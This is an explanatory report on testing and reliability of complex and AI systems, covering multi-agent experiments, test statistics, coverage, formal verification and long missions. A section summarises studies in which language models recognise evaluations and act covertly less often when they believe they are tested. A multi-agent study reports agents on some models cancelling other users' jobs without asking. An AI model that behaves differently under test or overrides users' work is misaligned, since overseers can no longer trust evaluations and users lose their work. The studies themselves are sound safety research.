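This study is weaker evidence than the work on Rasa because it covers only one application, and a program sorted the fixes by looking for keywords in the developers' short descriptions. Bilal and Mughal regard 44 per cent as a lower bound, because fixes without the keywords went into a general category, but a keyword can also put a fix in the wrong group. The two studies also measure different things, since Cao's team counted the connections that tests had exercised, while Bilal and Mughal counted repairs. The faults that Bilal and Mughal describe in detail were ordinary web faults, such as a form that failed only in a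 live browser, and none came from a language model's output. To catch such faults, somebody now runs each changed feature in a browser, as a customer in the second country would.

### Trading programs and the crash of May 2010

A company can test its own components together, but it can rarely test its system together with someone else's. Sculley and colleagues mention two investment firms whose models affect each other through share prices, so a fault in one firm's model changes what the other firm buys.

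The best-known case of this kind involved mostly conventional programs. On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already falling dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start of this "flash crash" to a mutual fund company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

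High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Such trades raise the volume without bringing in new buyers. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program with the 9 per cent rule raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500. According to the regulators, the selling program sold faster as the market became less able to absorb its orders. The futures price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

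Critics disputed the role of the selling program. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said that the program's orders were a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9 per cent of trading volume while they were being carried out. Nanex, a market-data company, argued from individual trades that the program had mostly waited for buyers and had not pushed the price down. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from transaction records that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the regulators' report had not mentioned, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year.

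Investigators had detailed records of the trades but still could not agree on the cause. Nobody could have run a full integration test beforehand, because no firm had its competitors' programs. Rival armed forces would have the same problem with autonomous weapons.

### AI agents that work as a team

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that they will soon interact with one another much more often, in settings such as shared code and markets. Two recent sets of experiments compare several agents with a single agent that does the whole job.

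Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave all the agents in a team the same goals. In one task they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the first goal required treating at least 27 people and cost at least

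(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose. In a second task, they built a program to recommend news articles, and most of the popular articles were misinformation. Each team had one manager that divided up the work and eight programmers that could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The table gives the difference in safety score between a team and a single agent, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

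| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task by testing a single agent or by testing the team on a different task.

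To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had a model read the records of each run. It noted whether any agent had tried the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. They tended to keep to their own assignments, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Controlling for the three behaviours shrank the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4 on the sepsis task, but only from 12 to 10 on the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them at random, so even the sepsis result does not prove that differences in these behaviours caused the gap.

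A group chat helped only some models, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective arrangement made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anybody's code, and had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the specification alone added 15. On the news task, the combination added 8.5 points, about two-thirds of what the teams had lost, while the safety lead alone added almost nothing.

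Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

All these models came from one company. On the programming tasks, a low safety score usually came with a better result on the other goal. Each agent in the teams did roughly what it was asked to do, and the harm came from work that no agent had been assigned. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar pattern in components that all work as intended.

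### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, removed the shared goal. Each agent worked for a different user, and all the users depended on something limited. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for computing. In another, four programmers wanted their changes added to a shared program before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, and the fourth was a group order or booking. Across 77 scenarios, the researchers compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody. They used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The results for the two Anthropic models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, were:

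| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for program changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, the researchers checked whether the final order respected one user's request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the teams did.

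The reasons differed by setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large groups never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents built on the OpenAI and Alibaba models often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. These interventions usually went with a higher total score, so the group could gain while individual users lost their work.

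More communication did not always help. Without any messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7 per cent of the optimum for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5. At the clinic, though, Opus 5 agents succeeded more often without messaging (81.0 per cent against 69.5), since they could still read shared notes about each patient. Lack of information was often not the problem there. In 80 per cent of the cases where the facts about a patient came in over several calls and Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, some agent held all the facts by the end.

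Timing mattered more in group orders. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the request had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The agent could check out while the request was still waiting to be added to that text.

The remedies differed because the causes did. A lead agent improved the sharing of the computing budget in groups of every size, and when told to rank jobs by value, it beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. For group orders, letting only a lead check out made no real difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. With this block, 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 orders succeeded when rerun, compared with 46 per cent when rerun unchanged. At the clinic, three added instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised Opus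 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator.

Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the gaps do not measure how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary use. The coordinator also saw everyone's requests, which separate users may not want to allow. Each remedy also needed someone with authority over the shared setting. An exchange can pause its own market for five seconds, and a booking site can refuse an order until an agent has read its messages, but agents that interact across several companies' systems may have no common operator who could do either.

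## How much safety a test programme can prove

Engineers who cannot list every interaction in a system can still run it many times and count the failures. They do not need to know the causes in advance, because a failure counts the same whether one factor caused it or ten. However, simple statistics limit how much safety the count can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system passes all n, a tester can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, that means a chance below 5 per cent, so the highest value the tester cannot reject is the one for which

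(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tester cannot conclude that from these trials. The same calculation gives the earlier figure of about 3,070 random tests for the ten-way failure.

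Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by another route. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Unless the observer has some other reason to trust it, a program that has run without failure for a given time has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. For example, after 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another 1,000 is one half.

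### Failure rates too low to measure

A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, though it formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of operation without a failure to show that a system meets the target.

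Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run it for 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which five repairs had cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent. They found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which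 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A good record on earlier projects helps only a little. If a company's method has worked on all n of its previous projects, and an observer had no opinion of the method beforehand, the chance that it works on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

Computers can run tests faster than real time, and this matters more for small neural networks than it did for the programs of 1993. To meet Butler and Finelli's target, a controller that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about 2.8 in 10¹⁵ of them. By the rule of three, showing this takes roughly 10¹⁵ trials without a failure. If a chip can run a small network a million times a second, 10,000 chips could run these trials in about 30 hours. But the tester would also need 10¹⁵ independent inputs that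 resemble real use, and a way to tell whether each answer was right.

### From test drives to Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. They used US rates of road deaths, injuries and crashes to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

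| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without one such event, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row applies the rule of three. The last row allows for some failures and gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

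Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, has since come close to the smaller of those figures. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured somebody, and Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had about 3.

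These are the company's own results, but an independent study found broadly similar ones. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The difference for this second group ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

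Waymo could produce this evidence partly because injuries are far more common than deaths, and partly because the difference is so large. In Kalra and Paddock's method, the distance needed to show that a car has a fraction A fewer failures than people is

n ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H),

where H is the human failure rate per mile. Raising A from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the distance by a factor of about 64, although the formula becomes rough when it predicts only a few failures.

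Waymo also accumulated these miles while carrying passengers, not in a test programme that ended before the service began. According to IIHS, it opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited operation in Austin in 2024. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo discloses voluntarily and others do not. Waymo bases its decision to release each version on a separate safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence). The crash record serves as a check afterwards, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about proof before release still holds.

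The record also does not establish the death rate. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and 271 million miles is about a fortieth of the distance needed to show a 20 per cent reduction in deaths. The comparison covers no freeways and no cities with much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash exposes fewer people to injury, and the injury rate may therefore overstate how safely the cars drive.

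### When a clean record misleads

The bound of 3/n assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates with an invented example how the mix of test cases affects the result. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Two testers both count correctly, but one measures an accuracy of 94 per cent using 900 cats and 100 dogs, and the other measures 86 per cent using 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

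The same difference affects the rule of three. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the bound becomes 3k/n. But if the tests leave out a situation that occurs in use, no finite k exists and the rule gives no bound. Distribution shift can cause this even after a sound test, when conditions change or the owner moves the system somewhere new.

The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards. Retraining is a much broader change than most repairs. D'Amour and colleagues found that even a new random seed produces a classifier that makes different mistakes. A tester who relies only on trials must therefore start counting again after each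 retraining. Waymo's cars have driven their miles with a succession of software versions, so the totals describe the average over those versions, not the latest one. Some systems keep learning in use, so they change without a new release.

A third assumption is that somebody recognises every failure. Most learned components have no reliable test oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes two partial substitutes. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, such as whether a picture keeps the same label after a slight blur. A model that gives both versions the same wrong label passes. In differential testing, testers give several models the same input and investigate disagreements, but they miss any mistake the models all make.

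If testers notice only a share d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n), though in practice they seldom know d. If they notice one failure in ten, for example, then after 3,000 trials that all look clean they can claim only that the rate is below one in 100, rather than one in 1,000.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used readings such as speed and steering-wheel position to detect an emissions test, and applied the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

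In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it, but Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found evidence that some do. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user, and the rate of covert acts in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But they found that a model acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

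If a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, only the tests it doesn't recognise provide evidence. Suppose it passes all 3,000 tests but recognises 99 per cent of them. Only the other 30 are informative, so the bound on the failure rate in real use is one in ten. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound slowly if the model fails to recognise a few of them, and not at all if it recognises every one.

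### Counting active units

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so researchers have looked for other measures. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. In the networks the paper examined, ten random inputs ran all the code but activated at most about a third of the units.

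Counting the units that tests activate has two weaknesses that code coverage shares only in part. First, a unit has no specification, so its activation can't be judged right or wrong. Second, the count ignores how units combine. In a layer of two units, one test that activates the first and another that activates the second give full coverage, even if no test activates both. A network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive units, but a handful of tests might activate every unit at least once.

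Experiments have also cast doubt on whether higher neuron coverage makes tests better. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues altered the programs that generate test inputs so that they sought higher coverage. The resulting tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and drew a narrower range of answers from the networks. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong and colleagues compared coverage with robustness to altered inputs across 100 networks and found a limited correlation.

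Some later measures cover combinations. Wiesbrock describes one adapted from a rule for aviation software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The version for networks checks how simple features combine into complex ones. Wiesbrock accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors, but objects that they do not show how well a network works in its intended conditions.

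### Covering the operating conditions

Testers can instead measure how much of the operational design domain their tests have covered. This domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of learned components to show that their test data include all the relevant combinations of conditions (completeness) in realistic proportions (representativeness).

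Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to measure completeness for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They described each encounter by the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they would be closest, and the system's previous advice. They divided the range of each variable into steps and counted the combinations:

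| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring previous advice | 192,000 |
| After removing encounters judged harmless | 76,416 |
| Of these, present in the team's existing data | 2,001 |

Some of the removals follow from physical limits. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 533 feet in ten seconds, and the team counted a vertical gap of 100 feet or less as a conflict. So with ten seconds left, another aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below cannot come into conflict if it flies level.

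The existing data held 1.97 million records but covered only 2.6 per cent of the remaining combinations, which shows that a large number of tests does not guarantee variety. Nobody had collected the records with coverage in mind. The method lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new simulations.

But most of the reduction came from decisions about what to leave out. Fixing one variable and ignoring another removed 99.7 per cent of the combinations, along with any interaction that depends on a climbing intruder or on earlier advice. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. That assumes the network would not tell the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft, which is the kind of unexpected behaviour a test should look for. Stefani and colleagues stress that a combination counts as covered after a single test, and that coverage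 does not show that the network behaves correctly there.

For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the test data with the expected conditions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the expected share of condition x and Q(x) is its share in the tests. The result is zero when the shares match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though these limits are rules of thumb and not regulations. With natural logarithms, Wiesbrock's tester who used mostly cats would score 0.36, and the one who used mostly dogs 0.68.

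The team applies this measure to one variable at a time, so it can miss gaps in the combinations. Suppose half of all journeys are in the dark and half are in rain. A set of tests with the right share of each would score zero, even if none was both dark and wet. Only the separate completeness check would find the gap. That check can't provide a failure rate, because it gives the same weight to a combination that occurs every day as to one that occurs once in a century.

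### What formal verification can prove

In formal verification, an engineer chooses a region of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program tries to prove that every input in X gives an output in Y. Take the unit described earlier, which computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.4, their sum cannot exceed 0.8, so the output is 0 throughout the region. Testing inputs one by one could not prove this, because the region contains infinitely many of them.

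In a larger network, the program can pass such ranges from one layer to the next, but they soon become too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges gives a range from −1 to 1, because it doesn't account for the outputs being equal.

The program can find the exact answer by treating each unit's active and inactive states as separate cases. Within each case the network is linear, so standard methods can solve it. The number of cases can double with every added unit, though good programs rule out most of them early. But Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

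Katz and colleagues tested their own program on 45 networks for a version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 units and five inputs. They proved, for example, that certain networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found a fault in one network. If it had just advised a weak left turn and the vertical gap between the aircraft was large, it should have either output "clear of conflict" or repeated its advice, but for some inputs it did neither. The fault involved previous advice, one of the variables that the VerticalCAS study left out.

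Pulina and Tacchella had verified very small networks by 2010, so UNIDIR's 2016 statement that nobody could formally prove the behaviour of a learned system was wrong. The narrower claim that nobody can prove a network is safe in general is still true, because a proof needs a precise property, and for many tasks no one can write down the property that matters.

What engineers can prove depends on the network's size and the kind of property. For small control networks with a few inputs, their proofs can cover a whole range of operating conditions, and sometimes the consequences of a long series of decisions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer combined limits on a network's advice with limits on how aircraft can move. They proved that some simplified systems would avoid every collision under those assumptions.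 When they relaxed the limits on aircraft movement, unsafe encounters became possible.

Image classifiers have far more inputs, so the property to be proved is usually much narrower, namely that small changes to the pixels of one picture will not change its label. By 2025 the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification programs, had included a classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for such properties. A proof for one picture does not cover other pictures, and it cannot establish that the original label was right. In 2026 Stefani and colleagues still wrote that formal methods often have difficulty with the size of deep networks.

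Proofs about language models have been more modest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at picking the largest number from a short list. They found that understanding a network's internal workings allowed shorter proofs. A commercial chatbot is harder to prove things about, both because it is much larger and because a program cannot check a property like "gives good advice".

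Even a correct proof may not apply to the running system. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. Jia and Rinard showed this for neural networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). Verification programs often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Jia and Rinard used this difference to construct slightly altered pictures that a network misclassified, even though a verification program had certified the network as safe against any change that small.

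## Why risk grows when a system works alone for a long time

A test may last for days, while a submersible or a software agent may work alone for months. The longer running time gives a failure more chances to begin, and isolation can make the harm worse because nobody is present to notice or repair the failure. These effects are separate, since a constantly supervised machine would meet just as many rare combinations of conditions over the same running time.

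### More hours, more chances

Exposure is the total time, or the number of decisions, during which a rare combination could occur. Suppose a harmful combination arises on average once in 10,000 hours. If that rate λ stays constant, the chance of meeting the combination at least once in T hours is

1 − e^(−λT).

| Period | Hours | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
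| One 90-day mission | 2,160 | 0.22 | 19% |
| Twenty identical vehicles for 90 days | 43,200 | 4.3 | 99% |

The machine in the last row is no worse than the one in the first. A 100-hour test without failures is weak evidence about how a machine will perform on a long mission. By the rule of three, it excludes only failure rates above one in 33 hours, and a machine with that rate would fail about 65 times in 90 days.

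If the failure rate is constant, a machine that is still working always has the same chance of failing in the next hour. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares this to radioactive decay. The machine in the table has a half-life of about 6,930 hours, or 289 days, so it has an even chance of surviving the next 289 days whether it is new or has already run for 289 days. Doubling the length of a mission squares the chance of success. High reliability therefore requires missions much shorter than the half-life. For a 99 per cent chance of success, a mission can last only about one-seventieth of the half-life, or 100 hours for this machine.

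The figure for twenty vehicles also assumes that they fail independently. If they all work in the same part of the sea and the combination depends on water conditions, they may all encounter it in the same week or not at all. The expected number of occurrences is still 4.3, but the chance of at least one is lower, and the operator is more likely to lose several vehicles at once.

### Surroundings that change during the mission

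The rate stays constant only if the surroundings do. A vehicle launched in spring may still be at work in autumn, with different water, different traffic and a dirtier lens. Hidden interactions are especially sensitive to such distribution shift because they need several conditions at once. If a failure needs k independent conditions, and each becomes c times as common, the failure becomes

cᵏ

times as common. If each condition behind the ten-way failure described earlier goes from holding a tenth of the time to holding half the time, the failure becomes nearly ten million times as common. A failure that needed only one of those conditions would become five times as common.

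When the rate changes, λT in the exposure formula gives way to the sum of the rate over the whole mission:

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

If the rate starts at one occurrence per 10,000 hours and doubles every 30 days, the chance of at least one occurrence in 90 days is about 52 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the rate stays constant.

Drift can also lower the risk, if the dangerous combination becomes rarer. It doesn't need much time either. The F-22s encountered their new condition within hours because they had flown to it. A long mission matters because more of the surroundings can change before anyone checks whether the earlier tests still apply.

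### State that builds up inside the machine

A machine's behaviour can also change while its surroundings stay the same, if it retains information from one hour to the next. The best-documented case involves a conventional program. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer handled time.

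The computer counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert the count into seconds, and it could do so only to 24 binary digits. The resulting error grew with the count, so the radar looked further and further from the right place:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
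| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the system could no longer track a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

The running time and the target's speed interacted, because the shift is proportional to their product. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often, run it for only a few hours in one place, and face aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. On GAO's figures, the shift for such an aircraft would be about 7 metres after three hours. In the Gulf, crews kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles more than twice as fast.

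Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so the risk depended on the time since the last restart rather than the age of the equipment. Testers who restarted the computer before every trial would never have seen the fault, however many trials they ran. The Army later did an endurance test to look for similar problems.

Others knew about the fault even though the crew did not. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had learned from Israeli data of a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* rejects the view that this was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because specialists understood the cause and had already written a correction. Ding blames the distance between the software's developers and its users.

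The state that AI agents build up is less regular. An agent's context is the text it is currently working from, including its instructions and the results of earlier steps. When the context grows too long, the surrounding software drops or summarises the older parts. Many agents also store notes in a memory for later use. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a stored note can be intact and still be wrong. For example, if a summary changes "not checked" to "verified", tests for damaged data will not detect the error.

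*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar loss of safety rules. Software that compresses an agent's context is meant to keep what is relevant to the task, but a rule against some action may not seem relevant until the agent is about to break it. An agent could therefore obey the rule throughout a short test but lose it in the third week of a mission.

Keeping the full history in context does not solve the problem either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites experiments in which web-browsing agents completed 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks. Their success rate fell below 10 per cent when the same tasks came after a long history, even though the information they needed was still in the context. Many lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive steps.

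Experiments on shortening the history have given conflicting results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models kept a running total correctly for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite on three other artificial tasks. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with a full history and by half with a shortened one. Mittal thinks that shortening the history removed earlier reasoning that the models still needed. This may explain the difference, since keeping a running total requires only the last figure.

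Restarting therefore works less well for an agent than it did for the Patriot. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Learning on board changes the network's parameters. Because the network uses the same parameters for many purposes, an update that helps a vehicle cope with murky water can also alter how it responds to something unrelated. After three months, the vehicle's network differs from the one engineers tested, and the copy they kept on shore no longer reproduces the vehicle's behaviour. Twenty initially identical vehicles may also have learned different things, so a good record for one becomes weaker evidence about the rest.

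### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

Even in a machine with no memory, one error can lead to more, because the machine's actions affect its later inputs. In imitation learning, developers train a system to copy the recorded decisions of an expert. Suppose a boat learns to steer along a channel from recordings of a skilled pilot. The pilot almost always keeps to the middle, so the recordings contain few views from near the bank. One wrong turn takes the boat close to the bank, where it has few examples to copy and is more likely to turn the wrong way again.

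Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for this reason the bound on the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar conditions and T the number of steps. If every mistake is isolated, the boat makes εT mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T errors, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected total is at most

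ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

If ε is one in 10,000, a journey of 100 steps has an expected 0.01 errors when mistakes are isolated and up to about 0.5 when they are not. For 1,000 steps, the figures are 0.1 and about 50. When mistakes are not isolated, a journey ten times as long can therefore produce a hundred times as many errors.

This is an upper limit, and a boat that can find its way back to the middle of the channel stays much closer to the lower figure. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner over several rounds of interaction, which gives it practice in the situations its mistakes create.

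In a language model, earlier mistakes can also do harm through the text in the context. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that isolates this effect. They gave each model a list that assigned a number to each of many common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task involved no planning and no outside knowledge. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ, and its chance falls to one half after

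ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps for an accuracy of 99 per cent and 693 for 99.9 per cent.

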